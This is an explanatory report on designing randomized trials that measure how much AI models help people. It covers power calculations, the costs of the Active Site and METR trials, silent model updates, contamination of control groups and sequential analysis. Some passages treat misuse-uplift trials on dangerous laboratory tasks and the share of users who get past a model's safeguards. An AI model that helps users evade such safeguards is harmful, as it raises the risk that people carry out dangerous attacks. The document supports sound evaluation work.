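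The same rule applies to outcomes on a scale, such as loneliness. If d is the difference between the arms in standard deviations, each arm needs 2(z_α + z_β)² / d² participants, or about 15.7 / d². Researchers who paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants planned for a difference of 0.3, which takes 175 people per arm. They found a difference of 0.10, which would take about 1,570 per arm to detect reliably with a single measurement per person. Repeated surveys like theirs reduce that number by an amount that depends on how closely each person's answers agree from one survey to the next.

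Often a developer only needs to know that a new version isn't appreciably worse than the old one, not that it's better. To test this, researchers use a non-inferiority test, in which they set a margin, the largest loss they will accept. The new version passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. In practice, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) has to lie above minus the margin.

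*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify uses these tests. A change meant to increase music listening might also have to pass a test showing that podcast listening has not fallen by more than the margin. Spotify calls outcomes like podcast listening in this example guardrail metrics.

If both assistants really have a 50% success rate, showing that the new one is less than five points worse requires about 1,570 people per arm. Showing that it is less than two points worse requires 9,800. Finding no significant difference in an ordinary test doesn't show that the new assistant is nearly as good. With 55 people per arm, the margin of error is about 19 points, so even if both arms did equally well in the trial, the new assistant could actually be far worse.

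A release decision usually involves several guardrails, which increases the required sample further. Schultzberg and colleagues show that when a change must pass every non-inferiority test, the company can keep the same false-alarm limit for each test but must raise each test's power. With five independent guardrails at 80% power each, a new version exactly as good as the old one would pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Dividing the 20% risk of a miss among the five tests means each needs 96% power, which increases the sample by about 75%.

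Choosing the margin takes judgement, because statistics cannot determine it. Hickey and colleagues similarly say that the smallest effect worth detecting in medicine has to come from clinical judgement. With AI models, small declines can also add up across releases. If a company releases seven models a year and allows each to be up to two points worse than the last, users could end the year 14 points worse off even though every release passed. Also comparing each model with a fixed older one would reveal the decline, as long as the older one remained available.

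### Rare harms

When a rare harm doubles, the formula simplifies to about 23.5 divided by the rate in the control arm. At any such rate, the trial needs enough people to produce about 24 cases in the control arm and 47 in the other. That takes 23,500 people per arm if the control rate is 1 in 1,000, and 235,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. Yet in a service with ten million users, a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 means the harm affects another thousand people.

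Drug researchers often define safety outcomes less precisely than the benefits they set out to measure, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024). Random errors in classifying harms usually make the two arms of a trial look more alike, so the trial needs even more participants to detect a difference.

By the rule of three, if none of the n people in a trial experiences the harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

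If none of 1,000 users comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 people with no cases. If none of 55 novices with AI succeeds at a dangerous task in a misuse trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, and that limit applies only to people like the participants. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a report of no cases means little unless readers know how thoroughly researchers looked and how long they followed people.

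*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies the rule of three to a painkiller. The researchers planned to include 1,250 patients on the drug, which would put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But some emergency patients develop liver problems whatever they take, so the researchers expected about 16 cases in that group and added a comparison group of similar size. Most harms attributed to chatbots also occur without them, so the rule of three can't replace a control arm for studying those harms.

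Drug regulators don't rule out rare harms before approval either. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval* cites research showing that a median of 1,708 patients took part in trials for each new drug approved in Europe. Even if all of them had taken the drug and none had suffered a particular harm, the rate of that harm could still be as high as about 1 in 570. To rule out harms as rare as 1 in 10,000, a pre-release trial of an AI model would need to be far larger than the trials behind a typical new medicine.

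### How large AI trials have been

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. A trial with 110 people split equally between two arms can reliably detect a rise in success rate from 50% to 75%. Its chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% is only about 8%, slightly above the 5% false-alarm rate. With 5,000 people, the smallest difference a trial could reliably detect is about four percentage points.

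A trial with many participants can still have few in each group. The month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues had 981 participants split across nine conditions, or about 109 in each. With groups of that size, the smallest difference the trial could detect between two conditions is about 0.38 standard deviations. Combining conditions, for example to compare everyone who used text with everyone who used a particular voice, gives groups of about 327 and lowers the detectable difference to about 0.22.

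The formula gives n, the number of people whose data researchers can use, so a trial has to recruit more than that. Hickey and colleagues advise dividing n by 1 − x, where x is the share of participants expected to drop out. Online studies of chatbots can lose many participants. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), which tested whether conversations with AI correct financial misconceptions, recruited 423 people for its first study and kept 239 after excluding those who failed attention checks, finished too fast or sent too few relevant messages. At that rate, a trial that needs 1,560 people per arm would have to recruit about 2,760 per arm.

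Recruiting more participants makes up for losses only if the losses are random. The third study in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* kept 44% of participants in one condition and 71% and 80% in the other two. Those who remained may have differed between conditions. If so, a larger sample would make the comparison look more precise but leave it biased.

People who ignore their assignment also shrink the measured effect. If a tenth of the AI arm never uses the model and a tenth of the control arm uses it secretly, it falls to about 80% of its full size. The trial then needs 1 / 0.8², or about 1.6, times as many people.

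If researchers can't recruit enough people, Hickey and colleagues suggest using outcomes that occur more often, choosing a less varied group of participants, or having several centres work together. They also report that some methodologists accept small trials because other researchers can later combine the results. Combining results suits AI poorly unless the trials use the same model or similar ones. Five trials of 110 people each on five successive models would yield an average across all five, with little information about the newest.

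Trials can also randomize tasks instead of people. In a trial of AI coding tools, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from only 57 developers. Each developer did some tasks with AI and others without it, so differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out. METR acknowledges that assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial would have less statistical power. But randomizing tasks can't measure an effect that carries over from one task to the next, such as a decline in people's skills.

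### An argument against aiming for statistical power

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reject the idea that these studies should seek statistical power. Their paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), describes a trial that randomly assigned ten employees without laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Participants had up to two three-day attempts to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four with AI and three without it had done so.

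If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least that large in favour of AI would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the pilot was too small for a statistical conclusion, but they don't regard a larger hypothesis test as the natural next step. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They also say that regulators and designers don't currently use such studies to make go/no-go decisions that require one unambiguous answer.

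They would prefer that researchers divide a task into segments, let participants attempt every segment even if they fail the previous one, and record their mistakes. This can reveal how AI helps or hinders someone. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observers could see from such mistakes where people depended on the model, and therefore where a safeguard might work. For example, a developer could make the model refuse to give detailed instructions for certain laboratory equipment.

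One proposed rule of thumb is that the AI arm should have about as many people as one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If a determined attacker gives up after only 1% of failures, the arm should have at least 100 people. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average, so even a 1% chance of success per attempt would matter. But if each of 100 participants has a 1% chance of success, the trial has only a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. By the rule of three, a 95% chance takes about 300 participants.

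The case for observing participants in detail is strong. At Active Site, the results on the 22 smaller steps and the chat records were more informative than the count of nine people who finished the core sequence. A single novice who succeeds with AI can also reveal a route that a developer should block, whatever the average effect.

The argument against statistical power is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to randomize and recruit more of them, because one unusually able person can change the result of a small trial. With five people per arm, detailed notes can show that the model misled someone about a button, but not that people did better with the model than they would have without it. Some developers also base decisions on thresholds, as Amazon did when it changed its model because of the radiological plans. The Los Alamos approach is better suited to designing safeguards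 and working out what a larger trial should measure than to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also consider these studies too slow and expensive to repeat for every release. They propose one or more large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people. Researchers would then turn those findings into tests they could run quickly on each new model.

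### What participants cost

METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. Online trials cost far less per person. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends that researchers who recruit through the company pay participants at least $12 an hour, and requires at least $8. Prolific adds a fee of one third of that pay for universities and nonprofits, and about 43% for companies. At the recommended $12, an hour of one person's time costs a university or nonprofit about $16 and a company about $17.

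At the university rate, a one-hour trial with 3,120 people would cost about $50,000 in participant payments and fees. The 78,500 people needed to detect a rise from 50% to 51% would cost about $1.3 million. Detecting a rise in a harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would cost $7.5 million, if researchers could recruit enough people and an hour were long enough for the harm to appear. Real online studies are often much smaller. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), which studied how people and chatbots change each other's opinions, paid 266 people $3 each for about 15 minutes, or $798 before fees.

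A longer trial need not cost much more if participants spend little time on it each day. Five minutes a day for 28 days adds up to two hours and twenty minutes, or about $37 per person at the university rate, although researchers may have to add bonuses to keep people from dropping out. The main drawback of a month-long online trial is that the results arrive later.

Specialists are more expensive, and low pay can change who takes part. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. METR cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour between its first and second trials of AI coding tools, and believes the cut helped make the second trial's sample unrepresentative. It thinks the larger cause was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

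The AI can be a minor expense. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) includes a budget of $11,000 to $15,000 for a proposed online study of group discussion, with 750 people in five arms of 150. Participants would receive $9,000 to $11,250 in total for an hour each, and human facilitators $2,000 to $3,000. Using the models would cost only $200 to $400, or about 50 cents a person at most. The budget excludes researchers' salaries and Prolific's fee of at least $3,000.

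Drug trials are at the other end of the scale. *From Signal to Certainty* gives a median cost of about $19 million for a pivotal trial, the kind that supports an application for approval, with a range from $5.9 million for 100 patients or fewer to as much as $77.2 million for more than 1,000. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found published medians from $19 million to $200 million for a single late-stage trial. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of $708 million for the whole process of developing a drug, including failures and the cost of capital.

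Even the Active Site trial cost only a tenth as much as a typical pivotal trial. But a drug's approval trials can support its sale for many years, while the newest AI model has a successor within weeks. A developer that had to repeat the trial for every major release would pay for it six or seven times a year. Two shared trials a year, as METR's essay proposes, would cost about $3.8 million at the same price.

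### Staff, fixed costs and the price of another arm

For comparison, METR's essay estimates the cost of creating two biology benchmarks at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 outperformed most experts, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research. Testers can run a finished benchmark on a new model at little extra cost, while a repeated trial needs new participants. The essay argues that models now outperform experts on most such benchmarks within months, after which the scores no longer help to rule out risk. This narrows the gap in annual cost, but a benchmark is still much cheaper for comparing one model with the next.

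According to the essay, the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can manage a trial's operations. A team of four spent more than a year on the Active Site trial. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval, recruit participants and check hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice. If each trial took a year, producing a result every six months would require two such teams. The essay's author expects later trials to go faster because the team has already solved many of the practical problems. The author has an interest in the argument, since the essay also advertises jobs at Active Site. But four people for a year is a small workforce for a trial of this kind, so the shortage is plausible.

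An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could serve as participants in pilots, to find broken tasks cheaply. But agents probably can't supply a reliable guess at p₁, because simulated patients matched real people poorly in the Oxford medical trial.

According to the essay, most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants. This is clearly true if the same participants get another model to choose from, as Active Site's did when GPT-5 came out. But to measure the new model's effect separately, researchers need another arm, with as many people as the power calculation requires.

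A new two-arm online trial that can detect a rise from 50% to 55% costs about $50,000 in payments and fees. Adding an arm to an existing trial costs half as much, because the new model can share the control arm. The saving in staff time is probably larger than the saving in payments, because the tasks, ethics application and analysis plan are already in place.

Adding an arm costs much more in a laboratory. Active Site's sessions totaled 156 hours per participant. At an assumed $20 an hour, paying 77 more people would cost about $240,000, or 13% of the trial's total cost. The two arms worked in separate rooms, in morning and afternoon shifts, so a third arm would also need more space or another shift, plus materials and supervisors.

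Fixed costs dominate only in small trials. Detecting a doubling of the odds of success takes roughly 400 people per arm. At the same assumed rate, pay alone for a trial that size would be about $2.5 million, more than the original trial's entire budget.

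## When the model, its users and the comparison group change during a trial

Sample-size calculations assume that everyone in an arm receives the same thing throughout a trial. In a trial of an AI model, the provider may update the model before the trial ends. Participants may get better at using it or become unwilling to work without it, and people in the control group may start using AI themselves.

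### When the provider changes the model

Intervention fidelity is the degree to which participants receive the treatment the researchers specified. Paskov and colleagues drew nine difficulties from their 16 interviews and rated how specific each is to language models. Only intervention fidelity got the highest rating, because trials in other fields offer little precedent for a treatment that its maker can change remotely without telling anyone. The team approached 53 people and, in July and August 2025, interviewed the 16 who agreed. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence about what outside researchers can see than about what developers know of their own updates.

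Trial participants use a trained model along with the provider's standing instructions, which users don't see, its filters for dangerous requests, and tools such as web search. A change to any of these can alter a trial's results. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity study around public models that could run code and install software. One model then began refusing more requests, though its name stayed the same, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewee said that an unnoticed update like this during a three-month study would mean "comparing apples and oranges".

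The longer a trial runs, the more likely it is that an important change will happen during it. If such changes came at random, once every 50 days on average, the chance of at least one would be 2% in a one-day study, 43% in a 28-day trial and 67% in an eight-week trial.

An invented example shows what an update does to the result. Half of a control group succeeds at a task without AI. The old version of an assistant raises success by 4 points, to 54%, and the new version raises it by 10 points, to 60%. The provider switches everyone to the new version halfway through the trial, and equal numbers of people take part before and after. The researchers will find an effect of about

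0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 points

Neither version has a 7-point effect. The figure also depends on when the update happened. If the switch had come a quarter of the way through the trial, the researchers would have found an effect of 8.5 points.

Researchers who know when the model changed can compare the arms separately before and after that date. This preserves the benefit of random assignment but takes far more people. By the formula used for the other sample sizes, a trial needs about 790 people per arm to detect the 7-point average effect with 80% power. Detecting the 6-point difference between the two versions takes about 4,300 per arm, because researchers must estimate two effects, each from half the participants, and subtract one from the other. Another problem arises when each person uses the assistant for weeks, because habits formed with the old version carry over into their use of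 the new one.

In this example, the update reached the whole AI arm at once. Paskov and colleagues explain that the comparison with the control group can then remain valid, but it measures the effect of a changing service over a particular period.

Updates that reach only some participants can distort a trial's result more than updates that reach everyone. Suppose both arms use the same assistant, but in one arm it has instructions to ask more questions, which in fact make no difference to users' success. Halfway through the trial, the provider moves only that arm to the new version. Its success rate rises by 6 points for the remaining half, and the researchers credit the instructions with a 3-point gain that came from the update. If both arms had received the update on the same day, their success rates would have risen equally and the difference would have stayed at zero.

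An update can also split a single arm between versions, for example when a provider gives a new model to paying subscribers first. Researchers can still compare the whole AI arm with the control group to get the average effect of that mix of versions. But comparing subscribers with the rest of the AI arm won't reliably show which version is better, because subscription wasn't randomized and people who pay for an assistant may be more practised with it.

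### Choosing which effect to measure

A team can prevent some of this confusion by accounting for updates when it chooses which effect to estimate (the estimand). It can estimate the effect of a fixed snapshot of the model, of the service as it changes, or of a principle that many versions share.

A snapshot is a model version that the provider keeps available unchanged. Testing one gives the clearest answer about a particular model, which a developer needs when deciding whether that model crosses a safety threshold. Other researchers can also repeat the trial while the snapshot is available. *Principles and Guidelines* lists fixing the model version as one way to ensure that a difference between arms comes from the AI system under test. Two reporting standards for medical trials, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, already call for a description of the version used and how updates will be handled,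 although both were designed around products that mostly stay the same.

Snapshots require cooperation from providers. Paskov and colleagues propose that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and label changes to both the model and its surrounding configuration. For sensitive systems, providers could give researchers access in a secure environment instead of releasing the snapshot publicly.

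Ordinary notice periods don't provide such a guarantee. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is shorter than the three-month study the interviewee described. A provider also can't promise access if a government orders otherwise. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) explains that the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 followed a US export control directive. Researchers can put the same test questions to the model every day, which may reveal a silent update but won't restore the old version.

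A snapshot can also make a trial less realistic. Researchers who access a fixed model through an API usually have to build their own chat interface, without the memory, search tools and other features of the consumer app. The results may therefore misrepresent how the app affects its users, even if nothing changes during the trial.

Measuring the service as it changes may be more useful to a school deciding whether to give pupils an assistant, or to a health service deciding what to tell patients, because users will get the updates too. The Active Site trial did something like this by giving participants access to new models as they came out. Researchers need to record which versions people used and when, and report the effect as specific to that period. If the service improves quickly, an average over the whole trial will understate what it can do by the end.

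In 2015, David Mohr and colleagues proposed "trials of intervention principles" for health apps and websites that kept changing during trials. For an AI tutor, such a trial might test the principle of giving hints before answers. Researchers would write down what counts as a hint, let the provider improve the rest of the tutor, and check that each new version still gives hints first. The control could be the same tutor giving answers immediately, with both arms receiving every update at the same time.

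This estimand is the most likely to remain useful after a model is replaced. A developer can use it to design the next tutor, but not to establish that a particular release is safe. Using it this way also assumes that the principle works much the same way in every version. Hints may teach pupils a great deal with one model but be useless with another that often misunderstands the question.

### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

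Even if the model stays fixed, its users can change. An AI company employee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from a model now and much more after six months of learning to use it. In METR's trials with software developers, people who had become used to AI didn't want to be in the control group.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average they had worked on their own project for five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7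 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time. The outcome was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Allowing AI increased completion time by 19% (95% interval: 2% to 39%) across 246 tasks that took two hours on average. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, so the team used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

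Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations. Developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex, the tools were unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions), and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Better tools could plausibly remove some of these obstacles, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

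METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the original trial. By then, many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much of a programming task by themselves. The ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

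*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust these estimates. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they would have had to do about half of their work without AI. Participants chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% said they held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty hours without it.

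An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would halve the time on four of them and save 5% on the other six, so the average saving is

(4 × 50% + 6 × 5%) / 10 = 23%

If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the average over the remaining seven is

(1 × 50% + 6 × 5%) / 7 ≈ 11%

Random assignment still works in both cases, so the trial gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks that the developer submitted. But those tasks are no longer a fair sample of the developer's work. Recruiting more developers wouldn't help if they withheld tasks in the same way.

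Some problems also arose after randomization, and problems at that stage can bias the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

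METR (2026) concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. This seems right, because the missing developers and tasks are probably those where AI saves the most time. The true saving is therefore likely to be larger than the estimates, and the results can't put an upper limit on it.

A control group without AI may also become more expensive to recruit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it relied on Claude to estimate the salaries. The finding still fits METR's concern that trials could cost more as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

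The survey is a cheaper alternative to a trial, but it depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between AI's believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

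METR also considered several new trial designs. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment, but people who rely on AI would be even less willing to enrol. METR could also give everyone the same task, which would prevent developers from withholding tasks but would be less realistic than studying their own work.

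METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, used a fixed task and gave the control group an older model instead of no AI. It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

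Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot compares only two models on one task, and it can't show how either compares with no AI. In principle, researchers could combine a series of such comparisons. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI (an invented figure), Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. This only works if the people and tasks are similar in both trials, and any error in either estimate carries through to the final figure.

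### Control groups that use AI

A control group always has some technology. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that programmers already had autocomplete before the AI assistant Copilot arrived, so trials of Copilot measured what it added to autocomplete. In METR's first trial, the condition without AI still allowed search engines, some of which use AI to produce results. A control called "internet only" therefore includes more AI as search engines and websites adopt it.

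AI can look less powerful as it spreads, because the comparison group improves too. Suppose that in one year 50% of people succeed at a task with the internet and 60% with an AI model, an effect of 10 percentage points. A year later, the figures are 58% and 65%. The measured effect has fallen to 7 points, although people in both arms are doing better. If the task were dangerous, a developer that watched only the difference would conclude that the risk was shrinking while more people became capable of causing harm. Publishing the success rate in each arm avoids this mistake, and comparing the AI arm with a fixed, older benchmark of human performance can also help.

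Contamination occurs when people in the control group use the AI that the protocol forbids. An interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug, while people in an AI trial can easily open a model in their browser. In METR's first trial, the team found rule-breaking in only three of 54 screen recordings, and a similarly small share of the control group in the Active Site laboratory reported using AI. But METR had developers record their screens and Active Site filtered its network, so we can infer little from these low rates about a months-long online trial without such checks.

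The smaller measured effect may lose the developer some good publicity in a trial of a helpful assistant. It is more serious in a misuse trial, because a model can appear to add little danger when members of the control group were secretly using a similar one.

Researchers can monitor computers, supply restricted laptops, or schedule the arms at different times. They can also offer an amnesty after the study, so participants can admit to using AI without losing their payment. Paying people for success makes their effort more realistic, but it gives the control group a reason to cheat.

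Removing rule-breakers from the analysis can create a new bias. If people in the control group turn to AI mainly when they are struggling, removing them leaves a stronger control group and makes AI look less useful. It is safer to analyse everyone in their assigned arm and report separately whether the result changes when known rule-breakers are left out.

Even participants who follow the rules can affect each other. A student with access to AI may teach a useful method to a classmate without access. To limit this spillover, researchers can assign whole classes to an arm instead of individual students. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing the unit of randomization to match how people influence each other.

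Assigning groups requires a larger sample because students in the same class tend to have similar results. The standard multiplier is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of students per class and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and ρ = 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many students. A trial that needed 770 individuals would need about 2,600, or roughly 105 classes. Spillovers between classes would remain possible.

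### Participants who know which arm they are in

Unlike patients in many drug trials, who can't tell whether they have received the drug or a placebo, participants in a chatbot trial know whether they are using the chatbot. Their expectations can affect the result, because someone who believes AI will help may try harder, and someone without it may feel disadvantaged and give up sooner.

Researchers can at least hide from scorers which arm each participant was in, as the Active Site and Amazon teams did. This reduces bias in the scoring, but participants who know their arm can still behave differently. It also doesn't help with outcomes that only participants can report, such as loneliness. The developers in METR's trial still believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so a trial that relied only on their impressions would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

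Whether participants' expectations are a problem depends on the trial's purpose. A company that wants to know what happens when it offers people an assistant may want to include the effects of expectations, since real customers have them too. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do needs to separate those effects from the model's. This is easier when the trial compares two versions behind the same interface, because participants need not know which one they have. Differences in speed or style may still reveal the version, so researchers should ask participants at the end to guess which one they had and check whether they do better than chance.

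### What an old result implies about the next model

A trial that avoids all these problems still estimates the effect of a particular model on particular people at a particular time. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that readers often confuse this with what will happen a few years after launch, when people have become much better at using AI. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers state which users, tasks, setting and AI system their results cover, and what further evidence would justify applying them elsewhere.

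For tasks on which better models help people more, an old result may give a lower bound on a successor's effect. If a model raised success by 10 points, a successor that is at least as good at every relevant part of the task should raise it by at least 10. This holds only if the users, task, control group and safeguards stay much the same. An imprecise original estimate also weakens the bound. An estimate of 10 points with an interval from 1 to 19 supports a lower bound of about 1.

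Trials of coding tools show that a result from one group of programmers is a poor lower bound for another group in a different setting, even when the second group has a better model. In summer 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They warned that the effect might not carry over to other tools or later dates. In METR's first trial, the following year, newer models slowed developers down. The models had hardly got worse, but METR's developers were working on their own tasks in code they knew extremely well.

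Results from the developers who took part in both METR trials fit the idea of a lower bound better. AI slowed the original 16 developers by 19%, but in the later trial it saved the ten who returned an estimated 18% of their time. The selection of tasks in the later trial probably hid some of the benefit, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, six developers are missing from the comparison, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly. The early result did hold as a lower bound, but it wasn't a useful one, because a manager who relied on it in late 2025 would have expected AI to waste time.

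Benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how far above the lower bound a successor will be. Hua tested this using the suspension of Fable 5, which forced its users onto other models, mostly Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and tracked how often their proposed code changes became part of a project within seven days. Relative to the other developers, Fable 5 users had a rate 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available than during the suspension, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

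Hua also followed developers through five other model upgrades. The rate fell by 0.9 points on average, with an interval from a fall of 1.9 to a rise of 0.2. Developers who switched did not complete significantly more changes per week than those who kept their old model.

These comparisons were not randomized, and the outcome had little room to improve. In the week before an upgrade, 94.5% of the developers' changes were already accepted within seven days. In a sample of changes from the suspension study, the person who proposed the change also accepted it 95% of the time. A better model could save its user hours of work, or produce much better code, without raising the acceptance rate. Hua's results are weak evidence that new models don't help, and don't contradict METR's finding of a 1.8-fold speed-up on a different kind of task. They are better evidence against assuming that an 11-point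 gain on a benchmark will produce a similar gain in any particular measure of real work.

A changing control group can also invalidate the lower bound. If free models improve faster than a company's own, the company's next release may add less to what people can already do, even though it is more capable than the last one. A developer might care about that difference when deciding whether its release increases risk. A government worried about the total number of people who can carry out an attack would care more about the success rate.

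Emotional effects offer no such bound, because they have no known tendency to rise or fall with capability. If a developer's next model is better at mathematics and flatters people less, an old trial of loneliness or dependence would overstate the harm. If the new model instead has a more engaging voice and a better memory, and people spend more time with it and less with their friends, the old result would understate the harm or have the wrong sign. Even if a successor is exactly as sycophantic as the version in a trial, people may use it more or less than before, or for different purposes.

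Safeguards can also make a more capable model's effect smaller than its predecessor's. Suppose a model raises success at a dangerous task by 20 percentage points among people who get its full help, and 90% of users get past its safeguards. Its overall effect is 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, assuming that those who get through benefit as much as the others would have. A more capable successor could raise success by 30 points with full help, but if only 20% of users get past its stronger safeguards, its overall effect is 6 points. The old result is then no longer a lower bound on the new model's effect. If someone later publishes an easy way around the new safeguards and 90% of users get through again, the effect rises to 27 points, and a trial from the month before would greatly understate it.

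Measuring a model's help separately from its safeguards makes results easier to transfer. The Active Site trial gave participants models without the usual safety classifiers, so it came closer to measuring what the models could contribute if those filters failed. Developers can test safeguards much more often than they can run an eight-week laboratory trial, including after each update to a filter. They would then have evidence from a human trial of how much people gain from the model's full help, and from recent tests of how many people can get it.

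## Adaptive and platform trials that add new models as they appear

A team that wants evidence from real users on every major release could add each new model to one ongoing trial instead of designing a separate study each time. Medical researchers have run trials like this for about twenty years. But the team would check its results many times before the trial ended, and ordinary significance tests become unreliable when repeated as data accumulate.

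### Why repeated checking misleads

Suppose two assistants are equally good. A team compares them after every 300 participants and plans to stop as soon as it finds a difference that is significant at the 5% level. A single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each further check adds to the overall risk. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, showed that five checks raise it to 14%. Five checks on separate groups of people would raise it to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The team's risk is lower because each check includes the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

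In a group-sequential design, researchers fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. The last column of the table gives the level that keeps the overall risk at 5%.

| Number of checks | Overall false-alarm risk if each check uses 5% | Level to use at each check instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

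Pocock applied the five-check rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last check, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis but was above the rule's 1.58% cut-off. Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive. The paper also includes a survey of 40 cancer trials. Investigators in 33 of them had analysed results while the trial was running, and most had no agreed rule for stopping.

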